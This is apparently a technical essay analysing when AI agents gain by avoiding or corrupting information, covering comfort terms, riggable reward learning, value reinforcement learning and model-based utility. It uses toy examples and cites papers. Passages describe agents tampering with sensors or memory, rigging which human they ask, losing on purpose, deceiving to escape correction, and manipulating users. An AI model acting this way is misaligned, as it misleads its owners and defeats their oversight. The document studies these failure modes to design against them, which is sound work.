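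Kőszegi cites studies in which 40 percent of high-risk patients declined a genetic test for breast and ovarian cancer, and 57 percent declined to learn their results for a type of colon cancer. The results were free and anonymous, so neither cost nor fear of an insurer's reaction seems to explain the refusals. He considers anxiety a very plausible explanation but doesn't claim the evidence proves it.

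His model also predicts when people will look. If every possible illness is fully curable, no diagnosis is bad news, and the patient always wants to know. This matches the pump agent whose comfort term comes after the repair. Anxiety also can't discourage precautions that require no new information, such as wearing sunscreen. For almost any starting belief, the patient accepts news that can move expectations only slightly, because a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance. The model therefore predicts that people will avoid the doctor only when the news could be serious. *Fantasy and Dread* reports an experimental result consistent with this. People could pay to avoid a herpes test, and they were three times as likely to avoid the test for the more feared type of the virus.

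The result about small news doesn't apply to the pump. Kőszegi assumes that even slightly better knowledge of the diagnosis improves the treatment, whereas the pump agent only chooses between repairing and not repairing. Listening to the pump wouldn't change that choice and would very slightly lower the average of √p, so the agent refuses to listen for any positive λ. One refusal does the owner no harm, but an agent that judged each small clue separately could turn down a series of clues that together would have revealed the fault.

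### What an agent's choices reveal about its comfort term

In *Can anticipatory feelings explain anomalous choices of information sources?*, Eliaz and Spiegler (2006) accept that a concave comfort term makes an agent averse to information, but argue that such models can't explain much of the behavior economists built them to explain.

Adding a linear term to an agent's comfort doesn't change which information it chooses, so two agents can make identical choices while preferring opposite beliefs. Suppose one pump agent has comfort √p and another has comfort √p − 2p. The first prefers being certain that the pump is sound, and the second prefers being certain that it's faulty. Both lose 0.0944λ in comfort by inspecting, so they inspect in exactly the same cases. A tester who watches only whether an agent looks can't tell which of these beliefs it finds comfortable.

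Eliaz and Spiegler also consider a patient who wants the most accurate test when probably healthy and the least accurate one when probably ill. They prove that no utility function over Bayesian beliefs can produce this preference, even though it seems like ordinary anxiety. If an agent ranks full information above every other signal when it's nearly certain of some state, it must do so at every prior. The same holds for ranking full information below every other signal.

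This is consistent with the pump agent, which with λ at 1 inspects at a prior of 0.8 and refuses at 0.5, because at 0.8 that agent doesn't rank a full inspection above every other signal. Suppose it could instead use a test that flags every faulty pump and mistakenly flags one sound pump in sixteen. A flagged pump then has a 20 percent chance of being sound, and the agent repairs every flagged pump.

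| λ | No inspection | Full inspection | Test with false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.925 |
| 1 | 1.694 | 1.74 | 1.787 |
| 2 | 2.589 | 2.54 | 2.649 |

An agent without a comfort term chooses the full inspection. With λ at 1 or 2, it chooses the test with false alarms, because a flag that may be mistaken leaves it some comfort. An agent with λ at 1 would pass a check that offered only a choice between a full inspection and none. An agent with λ at 2 would refuse the full inspection but still accept the test with false alarms.

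Kőszegi proves that, under certain regularity conditions, an anxious patient goes either to the best doctor or to none. The pump agent shows that a designer can't assume every comfort term leads to this all-or-nothing choice.

Another of Eliaz and Spiegler's examples is a newspaper reader who leans toward one political side. The reader prefers a paper slightly biased toward that side to an objective one, and an objective one to a paper biased the other way. Eliaz and Spiegler prove that a Bayesian who cares about beliefs can't have this ranking at every prior that leans the same way. The bias makes favorable stories more frequent, but a reader who knows about it finds each one less convincing.

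They discuss repairing the theory by giving up expected utility, by letting utility depend on the prior as well as the posterior, or by giving up Bayesian updating. They find the last option the most reasonable.

Their objections matter less to a designer who has the reward formula and can calculate the agent's behavior from it, while economists have to try to infer the utility function from observed behavior. The objections do apply to anyone testing a trained agent from outside. Such a tester should vary the prior and offer flawed tests alongside good ones. Even then, the tester can't expect the agent's choices of information alone to reveal which belief it prefers.

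### Comfort that depends on forecasts or earlier beliefs

The curvature of a comfort term isn't always obvious from its description. A designer might, for example, reward an agent for the utility it expects from acting optimally on its beliefs. *News Media as Suppliers of Narratives (and Information)* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2024) uses a utility of this kind to model people who follow the news for hope. This expected utility is V(p) again, which is convex, so these readers would never turn down full information for a slanted report. With λV(p) as its comfort term, the pump agent gains an extra 0.14λ by inspecting.

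Eliaz and Spiegler have to add false narratives, which are causal models that omit something, to explain slanted news. In their "empowering narrative", outcomes depend on what people do and not on circumstances. This narrative, combined with an optimistically biased signal, can give readers more hope than the truth would. So a reward for optimistic forecasts can favor looking when the agent's world model is correct, but still reward poor information when the model omits a cause.

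A designer could also reward changes in belief. If the reward is proportional to each change, the changes add up to the final belief minus the first one, so the total reward is linear in the final belief and harmless. Duraj and He study the case where each additional bit of news in one period matters less than the last. Splitting good news across several periods then brings more utility than delivering it all at once, and splitting bad news hurts more.

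In their model, whether a person wants to follow events as they happen depends on which outcome that person prefers. For example, candidate A will lose a televised debate by making even one gaffe. Provided A's supporters don't mind losses much more than they enjoy gains, they want to watch live, because every minute without a gaffe is good news. B's supporters would rather read the result the next morning. Unlike in Eliaz and Spiegler's 2006 model, the choice of information reveals the preferred outcome, because utility depends on the earlier belief as well as the current one.

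How an outcome feels can also depend on what the agent expected. *Utility from anticipation and personal equilibrium* (Kőszegi, 2010) describes an employee who will get a bonus of either $10,000 or $20,000. If she stays uncertain, she will end up either disappointed or pleasantly surprised. If she dislikes disappointment more than she likes pleasant surprises, she prefers to find out early, even if living with uncertainty doesn't bother her.

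The same could happen to a pump agent that loses half a point for every point by which the pump's final condition falls short of the agent's forecast. If the agent leaves the casing shut, it forecasts 0.8, and there is a 20 percent chance that the pump's condition falls 0.8 short, so the agent expects to lose 0.08. If it inspects the pump and makes any necessary repair, its forecast is exact and it loses nothing. The penalty therefore raises the gain from looking from 0.14 to 0.22.

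### When an agent without a comfort term avoids information

A condition agent can also have reasons not to look, the simplest being that looking would lose more than it gains. If opening the casing reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2, the agent should leave it shut, since the inspection is worth only 0.14.

An inspection's value also depends on how long its result remains useful. Suppose the pump's condition stays the same for ten rounds unless the agent repairs it, and a single repair lasts for all ten. Leaving the pump alone brings 8, inspecting it and repairing if necessary brings 9.94, and repairing without looking brings 9.7. The inspection is therefore worth 0.24, the difference between the last two figures. This is less than ten times 0.14 because, over ten rounds, repairing without looking is better than leaving the pump alone.

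The agent may also have a strategic motive for not looking. In 2000, the economists Carrillo and Mariotti analyzed this motive in people who lack self-control and stay ignorant to discipline their future selves. A machine could have the same motive if a later version with a different reward takes over. Suppose the later version replaces any pump that it knows to be faulty, at a penalty of 1.5. A replaced pump is worth −0.5 by the present agent's utility function. Looking then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.7, compared with 0.8 for not looking. An agent that learns its goals from evidence can face a similar conflict, because its observations may change the goals it later pursues.

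The strategic motive can also come from another party, such as a manufacturer that replaces failed pumps for free unless the owner knew about the fault beforehand. If waiting for the replacement lowers the payoff by 0.1, an agent that keeps the casing shut expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98, more than the 0.94 it would expect from looking. Good's theorem assumes that each action has the same payoff in each state whether or not the agent has looked, and the warranty violates this assumption.

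Faulty updating can instead make an agent eager to look even when looking leaves it worse off. Eliaz and Spiegler's 2006 paper includes an agent that treats every signal as perfectly reliable. With a gauge that is right 60 percent of the time, that agent expects 0.94 from acting on the reading. It actually averages 0.788, less than the 0.8 it would have scored without the gauge, because it repairs many sound pumps and leaves some faulty ones alone. A Bayesian agent would still put p at about 0.73 after a "faulty" reading and leave the pump alone.

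The theorem is about the score the agent expects, according to its own prior and world model. If either is wrong, free information can reduce the agent's actual score even if the agent applies Bayes' rule exactly.

Good's theorem also assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility. Eliaz and Spiegler cite Wakker's 1988 proof that people who violate the independence axiom, one of the standard conditions for expected utility, may dislike information for that reason alone. So a designer who gives an agent a different rule for handling risk can't rely on the theorem.

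### Finding observation incentives in a diagram

The calculations so far take one observation at a time, which is slow for an agent with dozens of sensors. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) provides a quicker way to find out which observations could matter. A causal influence diagram has a node for the agent's decision, one or more nodes for its utility, and nodes for the other relevant variables. Arrows run from causes to effects, and dotted arrows into the decision show what the agent knows when it decides.

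An agent has an *observation incentive* for a node if knowing the node's value before deciding would raise the best expected utility the agent can achieve, which means the information has positive value. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The right number depends on the person's physical activity, which the system can't observe. The system does receive a step count from a fitness tracker, and this is useful because it carries information about activity. An estimate of walking distance based only on the step count adds no further information.

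To check a node in a diagram with one decision, the designer first makes sure that it isn't an effect of the decision, since the agent can't know such things in advance. The next step is to mark the decision and everything the agent already observes, leaving out the node being checked. Then the designer follows the arrows forward from the decision to a utility node and tries to get from there to the node in question:

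- Move backward along the arrows without passing through a marked node. It's possible to turn and move forward at any point.
- Move forward without passing through a marked node. On reaching a marked node, turn and move backward again.

If some route reaches the node, the agent may have an incentive to observe it. For the condition agent, the pump's condition and the repair decision both have arrows to utility, and the condition also has an arrow to the gauge. The designer can trace a route backward from utility to the condition and then forward to the gauge, so the gauge may be worth reading. If the agent already knows the condition from an inspection, that node is marked and blocks the route, so the agent gains nothing useful from reading the gauge.

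The diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. Whether there is one depends on the numbers. The gauge agent's repair decision and the pump's condition both affect the reading, so the diagram allows an incentive to inspect the pump. But the agent gains nothing from inspecting it if it can set the gauge to "sound" without losing anything.

The method also can't reveal an incentive to avoid information. Everitt and colleagues compare the best achievable utility with and without an extra dotted arrow, keeping the rest of the diagram the same. An agent can always ignore the extra input, so adding the arrow never lowers that utility. To represent a comfort term, the designer has to draw the choice to look as a separate decision, with an arrow to the agent's belief and another from the belief to utility. The rules above then can't determine whether the agent gains or loses by looking, because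 they cover only a single decision and the sign of the incentive now depends on the curvature of the comfort term.

### Working out the sign for a particular design

The designer can combine the preceding calculations in one formula. Here k is the cost of looking and q(o) is again the agent's belief after observation o:

$$\text{gain} = \Big[\sum_o P(o)V(q(o)) - V(p)\Big] + \lambda\Big[\sum_o P(o)c(q(o)) - c(p)\Big] - k$$

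The agent looks if the gain is positive and declines if it's negative. To apply the formula:

1. Find everything in the reward that depends on the agent's beliefs, including forecasts, reported confidence and penalties for surprise. Note whether each term comes before or after the agent can act on what it has learned. If a term depends on earlier beliefs or on the outcome as well, calculate it separately for each possible sequence of events, since c(p) alone can't represent it.
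2. List the possible results of looking, with their probabilities and the belief each would produce. Check that these beliefs average to the prior. If they don't, either the calculation is wrong or the agent isn't Bayesian.
3. Calculate the first bracket over the full period in which the result will be useful, comparing the best plan that uses it with the best plan that doesn't. If another agent or a person will act on the result, use what they would actually do, and include any reaction to the agent having looked.
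4. Calculate the second bracket, subtract k and read off the sign.
5. Repeat this for a range of priors and for less accurate versions of the same observation, since an agent that accepts a full inspection may still prefer a worse test.
6. Recalculate the outcomes using the best available estimate of the true probabilities. The agent's own model predicts whether it will look, and the true probabilities determine whether the owner benefits.

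The designer has to add up all the terms before judging the effect of any one. With p at 0.8, a condition agent would pay 0.05 for an inspection, and an agent with a comfort term of √p would accept a free one. If the second agent has to pay 0.05, its gain is 0.14 − 0.094 − 0.05, or about −0.004, so it leaves the casing shut.

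## Agents that gain by avoiding evidence about their own goals

The pump agent's reward formula is fixed from the start, even if the agent can't see the pump. Designers often can't specify what they want that exactly, so they build agents that start out uncertain about their goal and learn it from people's answers, choices or ratings. Such an agent can avoid information even if its reward has no comfort term. If feedback determines what counts as success, the agent may gain by not asking, or by asking someone whose answer will be easy to satisfy.

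### Three ways to learn which drink to make

Suppose an agent has to make one drink for its owner and thinks the owner is equally likely to want tea or coffee. Tea is worth 1 if the owner wants tea, coffee is worth 0.4 if the owner wants coffee, and an unwanted drink is worth 0. The agent can ask the owner, who will answer truthfully, or a colleague, who always says "tea". Asking does not reduce any of these values.

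| What the agent's score depends on | Ask the owner | Ask the colleague | Guess tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's actual wish | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The answer it hears | 0.7 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Its present average goal | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the owner's wish is a fixed fact, asking the owner lets the agent make the right drink every time, which yields 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. Asking the colleague gives it no information. So this agent asks the owner, just as the condition agent accepts a free inspection.

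If the agent adopts whatever answer it hears as its goal, it does best by asking the colleague. Its goal is then to make tea, and it scores 1 for doing so. The owner still wants coffee half the time, so the tea is worth only 0.5 to the owner on average.

The same agent may also choose not to ask the owner. Suppose the colleague is away and the agent is already sure that the owner will say "coffee". Asking would make coffee the goal, and the agent could then score at most 0.4. If it doesn't ask, its goal remains an even mixture of coffee and tea, and making tea scores 0.5. It therefore makes tea, even though it could predict that the owner wants coffee. An agent whose expected posterior equals its prior can't be in this position, because being sure of the answer would already have moved its belief to coffee.

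An agent can also avoid learning because it rates every plan by its current average over its possible goals. Tea is then worth 0.5 and coffee 0.2. If the agent asks the owner, it will make tea after one answer and coffee after the other, which scores 0.35 on its current average. Making tea without asking scores 0.5, so it doesn't ask. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* warns that such an agent would try to avoid learning to keep its later goals close to its current ones, and in the extreme case might remove its own ability to learn.

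### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of agents that learn their reward function while acting on it. It describes a learning process as a rule ρ that assigns a probability P(R | hₙ, ρ) to each reward function R after a complete history hₙ of actions and observations. The agent knows the rule, so it can predict how its actions will affect what it learns.

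A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on which environment the agent is in. Formally, there must be a distribution η that gives the probability of each reward function in each environment μ, such that

$$P(R\,|\,h_n,\rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R\,|\,\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\,|\,h_n,\xi)$$

where ξ is the agent's prior over environments. The agent's history matters only as evidence about its environment. Asking the owner about a fixed wish fits this definition.

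*Unriggable* learning is a weaker condition. Let e(hₙ) be the average of the possible reward functions after a complete history, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if, from any point hₘ in the history, the expected value of this average is the same for every policy π:

$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n\,|\,h_m,\pi,\xi)\,e(h_n)$$

The process is *riggable* if the agent's policy can change this expectation. That is the case when the answer becomes the goal, because the expected goal is an even mixture of tea and coffee if the agent asks the owner, but pure tea if it asks the colleague.

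A process can be influenceable even if it is unriggable, although every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Suppose the agent can ask either of two owners, Ada and Ben. Each is equally likely to say "tea" or "coffee", independently of the other, and the first answer becomes the goal. There is an even chance of either goal whomever the agent asks, so it can't rig the process. But if Ada would say "tea" and Ben would say "coffee", the goal depends on whom the agent asks, so the environment alone doesn't determine it. The agent will then ask whoever is nearer.

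In one of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the flip, the agent can reverse the goal, so that it wants the other side to win, without changing which side it will play. The goal is still equally likely to be a win for white or a win for black, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses the goal because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one. Unriggability stops an agent from making a goal more likely on average, but the agent can still arrange to have each goal when that goal is easy to achieve. Uninfluenceability prevents both.

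Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. Every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward functions, and therefore the same best behavior, if the set of environments is large enough. But the counterpart may need odd goals. If Ada and Ben would both say "tea", the counterpart's goal is one and a half times the tea reward minus half the coffee reward, which neither of them asked for. The theorem therefore doesn't make unriggable learning safe, and the chess agent still loses on purpose even though it has such a counterpart.

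### What a riggable agent will give up

Suppose asking the colleague now lowers the score by 0.1. The agent whose goal is the answer it hears still asks the colleague, because it expects to score 0.9 by doing so and only 0.7 by asking the owner. It then makes the tea it could have made straight away. Skipping the question would have scored 0.1 more whether the right goal was tea or coffee.

Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does it when following its best policy, and that for any riggable process, some relabeling of the reward functions leads the agent to do it, with the learning rule otherwise unchanged. A riggable process can therefore look harmless with one set of goals and fail with another. If coffee were also worth 1, the agent would gain nothing by choosing the colleague over the owner, but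 the process would be just as riggable.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate these failures in a small grid, where an agent asks its parents whether to become a banker or a doctor. Collecting money earns 10 if the goal is banking, collecting a stethoscope earns 1 if the goal is medicine, and each turn subtracts 0.1. The father is closer than the mother. Whichever parent the agent asks first sets its goal, but Armstrong and colleagues count the mother's answer as correct. They compare this agent with one that has an uninfluenceable goal, which is whatever the mother would say if asked.

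| Agent's knowledge of the parents' answers | What the ordinary agent does | Its own score | Its correct score | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | asks the mother, then collects the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | asks neither and collects the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
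| They agree, but on either with even odds | asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the second row, asking the father would take the agent two extra turns and lower its score by only 0.2. The agent could predict the answer but still doesn't ask, because hearing "doctor" would cut its own score from 4.9 to 0.7. The grid illustrates the theory but can't show how often trained systems behave this way.

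Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found a related pattern in language models trained on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. The parallel with asking the colleague is loose, because these models were maximizing feedback rather than learning a goal from it. But they too scored higher by treating people differently depending on how easily each person's approval could be won.

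### Putting the goal outside the agent's reach

Armstrong and colleagues show that a designer can use a counterfactual to make any learning process uninfluenceable. An agent told to maximize the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself. If the agent is instead told to maximize what someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, it gains nothing by writing its own note, because that note isn't evidence of what the person would have written. The drinks agent could likewise pursue whatever the owner would have said if it had gone straight to them and asked.

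Everitt and colleagues compare this method with *direct learning*, in which the agent treats the intended reward function as a hidden fact and people's feedback as evidence about it. Both methods require that feedback affect the world only through the agent's actions and carry no information about how the world works. Under these and similar assumptions, the agent's only reason to influence feedback is to make it more informative.

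An agent that seeks evidence about its goals can still be a problem, since it might forcefully interrogate its owner. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) prove that an assistant serving a person's preferences may need to interfere with what the person observes to learn those preferences. This happens when the person decides based only on immediate outcomes. The incentive to interfere disappears if the person plays optimally or can tell the assistant their preferences directly.

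Direct learning also requires a likelihood, meaning the probability of each piece of feedback given each possible goal. The agent never observes the true goal, so it can't learn the likelihood from data, and the designer has to supply it. Designers often assume that people act more or less rationally on their preferences, but this may be wrong for someone still learning a task. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that an observer can recover such a person's preferences in some settings, and that no such guarantee is possible in others. With a wrong likelihood, an agent may dismiss a genuine correction. For example, if it assumes that owners ask for coffee only out of politeness, hearing "coffee" won't change its belief about what they want.

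A counterfactual agent doesn't need that likelihood, but it must predict what people would have said. It may also ignore a correction they wouldn't have made in the counterfactual case. Making the process easier to correct brings back the original problem. Armstrong and colleagues think that any process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designer has to decide a lot in advance, including what counts as asking.

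Both methods also assume that people's wishes are fixed, but wishes change, sometimes because of the agent. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system that can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. At first Bob rates this influence at −100, but once converted he rates it at +100. A system that maximizes Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if the interaction lasts more than two steps. A system that maximizes his initial preferences won't convert him, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it will keep him one.

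Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each either risked unwanted influence or was too cautious to be practical. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far a system may shift a person's preferences or beliefs. Such a limit could stop the system from converting Bob, but someone still has to decide how much change is acceptable.

### Treating reward as evidence

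*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* introduces *value reinforcement learning*, which instead restricts the agent's actions. The agent treats each reward as evidence about a true utility function u*, which gives the worth of each state. It observes the reward r = d(u*(s)), where u*(s) is the principal's inner reward in state s and the self-delusion function d again represents any tampering.

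The agent keeps two sets of probabilities. B(r|s) is the probability of observing reward r in state s, including the effects of tampering. C(u) is the probability that u is the true utility function. Adding up C(u) over all the functions that assign r to s gives C(r|s), the probability that the state is truly worth r. Once the agent has observed r, it keeps only the functions that assign r to s, which gives C(u|s,r). The value of an action is then

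$$V(a) = \sum_{s,r,u} B(s|a)\,B(r|s)\,C(u|s,r)\,u(s)$$

This formula alone doesn't prevent tampering. All the remaining functions assign r to the state, so their average is r, and the agent maximizes expected reward like any reinforcement-learning agent. If it makes tea and fixes its sensor at 1, the evidence indicates that the owner wanted tea, and the action is worth 1, compared with 0.5 for making tea with an unaltered sensor.

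The remedy is to allow only *consistency-preserving* actions. For every state that the action might lead to, and every possible reward, B(r|s) must equal C(r|s). With an honest sensor, both give a probability of 0.5 to a reward of 1 for tea. With a rigged sensor, B gives 1 and C still gives 0.5, so the agent may not rig it. Replacing B with C in the average posterior gives

$$\sum_r B(r|s)\,C(u|s,r) = \sum_r C(r|s)\,\frac{C(u)\,C(r|s,u)}{C(r|s)} = C(u)$$

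An allowed action therefore can't shift the agent's expected belief about its goal in either direction. The value formula reduces to

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s|a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

The agent's objective no longer includes the observed reward, so the agent gains nothing by skewing it. It still learns from the reward it receives. The designer doesn't need to list the actions that count as tampering, because the agent only has to compare two probabilities.

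The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward, and extending it to longer sequences is an open question. It assumes that B and C agree whenever the sensor is honest, and that at least one action satisfies the condition. The claim that the agent learns the true utility function also assumes that the sensor stays honest unless the agent deliberately tampers with it. The condition alone doesn't guarantee this, because if every candidate function assigns a state a value of 0, a sensor stuck at 0 also satisfies the condition.

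The candidate utility functions must also depend on the state of the world, not on the sensor's reading. A function equal to whatever reward the sensor shows will fit every observation, and an agent that gives it enough weight will still tamper with the sensor.

Making B and C agree is the hardest part. One method starts with B and solves for C, using states in which the designer is certain that the sensor is honest. In a toy experiment with seven reward levels and ten candidate utility functions, two well-chosen states were enough. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent always chose a sensor stuck at the maximum reward, while under most settings the condition restricted the other agent to states with honest sensors. The number of known honest states must be at least the number of candidate utility functions divided by the number of reward levels, so a million candidates and seven levels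 would require about 143,000 states.

The other method starts with C, which requires the designer to specify how every state distorts the reward. A designer who could do that could build an agent to maximize the inner reward directly and wouldn't need the condition.

The condition also requires exact equality in every state an action might lead to, however unlikely. A learned model only approximates these probabilities, so a strict test could forbid every action. The 2016 paper leaves open how much error the result can tolerate and whether equality on average would be enough.

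### Agents designed not to know their purpose

In *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose*, Garcia (2024) proposes avoiding evidence as a safety feature. An *oblivious agent* has a hidden utility function that it can use to score states but can't inspect or change. It forgets the score of each state it chooses, and it can't deliberately delete anything from memory. Its total utility is the hidden score minus a penalty for what it knows about the hidden function.

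Garcia argues that designers will correct an agent that does something they dislike, and the correction will reveal something about the hidden function. Because this brings a penalty, the agent should work out what the designers want and do it. Suppose the hidden function gives tea 1 and coffee 0.4, the owner wants coffee, and a correction brings a penalty of 2. Making tea then yields −1 and coffee 0.4, so the agent makes coffee even though tea scores higher under its hidden function. Garcia claims that this works for any hidden function and works better as agents become more intelligent.

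The second claim is doubtful because a more intelligent agent may also be better at deception. If the agent can pass the tea off as coffee with probability P and the penalty for failing is k, making tea yields 1 − (1 − P)k. Coffee is better only if k is above 0.6/(1 − P), which is 6 when deception works 90 percent of the time and 60 when it works 99 percent of the time. Garcia points out that some penalty is always large enough unless the agent is certain to succeed. But the designer has to set the penalty without knowing how good the agent will become at deceiving people.

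The claim about any hidden function depends on what a correction reveals. An owner who says "I wanted coffee" reveals a preference for coffee. If the hidden function is unrelated to the owner's preferences, the agent learns nothing about that function and incurs no penalty.

Garcia acknowledges that the agent might gain by changing what its designers want, and that the method would probably work poorly until agents can model people's intentions well. In 2024 he thought no agent could yet do this well enough for a test, and he was unsure whether a language model could meet the design's requirements. More generally, keeping an agent ignorant may not make it safer. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) analyzes an AI that can defer to a person who may switch it off, and shows that giving the AI less information sometimes makes it defer less.

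The penalty can also discourage useful questions. In the original example, asking the owner raises the agent's expected score from 0.5 to 0.7. If the hidden function represents the owner's wish, the answer reveals part of it, and any penalty above 0.2 will make the agent guess instead of asking.

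## Defining the agent's utility over its model of the world

An agent that values a pump's actual condition needs a reward that depends on the pump, but it receives only measurements. Hibbard proposes a *model-based utility function*, in which the agent computes its utility from the pump's condition as represented in its world model. Gauge readings then matter only as evidence of that condition. Whether this prevents self-deception depends on which model the agent uses to score its plans and whether the designer can find the pump in a model the agent has learned.

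### Hibbard's two steps

In Hibbard's first step, the agent looks for the model that best explains its history h of actions and observations. Each candidate model q is a program that produces observations, partly at random, and its prior probability ρ(q) falls with its length, as in AIXI. The agent chooses

$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_q\, P(h|q)\,\rho(q)$$

where P(h|q) is the probability that q would produce the observations in h, given the agent's actions. For example, a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise gives the sequence 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128.

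Accurate readings fit two models equally well, one in which the gauge always shows the pump's condition and one in which the agent can set the gauge. The agent has to interfere with the gauge to find out which model is right, as in Cohen's camera test. Hibbard allows for such experiments with a training period. For the first M steps, the agent follows a separate utility function that drives it to learn about its environment, and then it switches to the one its designer cares about.

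In the second step, the agent uses the chosen model, written q₀, to work out what it can't observe. Let z be a possible history of the model's internal states. The utility of h is an average over these hidden histories:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z|h,q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h,z)$$

For the pump, z is the pump's condition, so the utility before any penalties is the probability that the pump is sound. If the agent sets the gauge to "sound", h records this action. A model that includes the effect of setting the gauge leaves the probability at 0.8, whatever the gauge shows. Hibbard therefore insists that utility depend on actions as well as observations. Without the actions, the agent couldn't take into account that it had set the gauge.

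### What the agent loses by overwriting its observations

Hibbard's first example has three hidden variables, s, r and v, each true or false. At every step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The variable s becomes true if exactly one of r and v was true the step before, and false otherwise, except that with probability 0.01 it takes the opposite value. Without these exceptions, the three variables either repeat a cycle of seven combinations or all stay false.

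The agent has two sensors, which normally show s and v. It can overwrite both with any values, which gives it a simple delusion box. Its actions don't affect the hidden variables. At each step it makes a guess, and its utility is 1 if the guess matches "the environment variable that is not observed" and 0 if it doesn't.

The designer doesn't tell the agent that r exists, but the agent can infer it because two variables can't produce a cycle of seven combinations. When the agent overwrites its sensors for a few steps and then stops, the cycle usually resumes at the point it would have reached without the interruption, so something outside the sensors must store information about the cycle. Hibbard argues that the agent will very probably learn the correct model, and he used a short program to check that no other set of rules of the same length fits the cycle.

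Since r is only s delayed by one step, an agent with working sensors can repeat the last value of s that it saw and score 1 every time. An agent that overwrites its sensors has to calculate s from old readings, and the random flips gradually make those readings useless. Hibbard doesn't give figures for the loss, but they follow from his rules:

| Steps without real observations | Chance that no flip has occurred | Expected score on the next guess |
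|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 200 | 0.13 | 0.55 |

The score falls more slowly than the chance of no flip because a single flip makes the agent's guesses wrong on only four steps out of seven, and a second flip can cancel the first. In the long run the agent does no better than tossing a coin. Nothing offsets these losses, because the false readings don't change r or the agent's model of r. Hibbard therefore proves that the agent won't overwrite its sensors once it has learned the correct model.

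In his second example, the agent must predict a variable that it observes directly. The variable keeps its value for three steps out of four and takes a random value on the fourth. An agent that watches the variable predicts three steps correctly and guesses the fourth, so it averages 0.875, while an agent that overwrites its sensor averages 0.5.

### What the two examples leave open

Hibbard acknowledges that he has two examples and no proof for a broad class of agents. He also points out that the result depends on the environment being partly random. If s followed its rule with probability 1, an agent that had learned the rule and the current state could predict r forever without further observations, and would score 1 even with its sensors overwritten. It would have no reason to overwrite them, but even a tiny reward for doing so would be enough to make it do it.

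The examples are also unusually favorable because the agent's whole task is to guess correctly, so anything that makes its beliefs less accurate lowers its utility. The owner of a pump instead wants the pump to work. An agent with that goal benefits from accurate beliefs only when they help it act, so if it couldn't make repairs, it would have no reason to inspect the pump.

Rewarding accuracy would also be dangerous in an environment that the agent can affect, unlike Hibbard's first example, where the agent can't influence r. A pump agent that scored 1 for correctly stating the pump's condition could earn that score by breaking the pump and reporting that it was faulty. A model-based utility function for the pump should therefore assign a value to the pump's condition and derive the value of information from that.

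### Scoring a plan by present or future beliefs

An agent that computes utility from its model still has to decide which model to use when it compares plans. It can score a plan by the belief it will hold once it has carried the plan out, or by what its present model predicts will happen to the pump. Let b′ be the belief the agent will actually hold afterwards, and leave penalties aside. The two scores are

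$$F(\pi) = E\Big[\sum_s b'(s)\,u(s)\Big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad N(\pi) = \sum_s P(s|\pi)\,u(s)$$

where F uses the future belief and N uses the present model. The expectation in F also comes from the present model, since the agent has nothing else with which to predict its future beliefs.

If the agent changes its beliefs only by applying Bayes' rule to its full history, the two scores are equal, because the expected posterior equals the prior. They differ when an action can change a belief in some other way. For example, suppose the pump agent can edit its own memory so that it will be certain the pump is sound:

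| Plan | Score by future belief | Score by present model |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the casing shut | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Edit the memory | 1 | 0.8 |
| Rig the gauge, remembering it | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Rig the gauge and erase the record | 1 | 0.8 |
| Inspect, and repair any fault | 0.94 | 0.94 |

An agent that scores plans by what it will believe afterward edits its memory and leaves a faulty pump in service one time in five, while an agent that scores them by its present model inspects the pump. The two methods differ more if the agent has already found a fault. Repairing the pump then scores 0.7 by either method, but editing the memory scores 1 by future belief and 0 by the present model.

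Both agents use the condition agent's utility function, which has no term for comfort. The future-belief agent goes wrong only because of when it applies this function, so a designer who checked the function alone would find nothing wrong.

Hibbard's equations allow either reading. The most probable model depends on the history, so a longer history may favor a different model. In his proof, however, the agent uses the model it has already learned to predict the consequences of overwriting its sensors. His framework also gives the agent a complete history that it can't edit, which rules out the two memory plans in the table.

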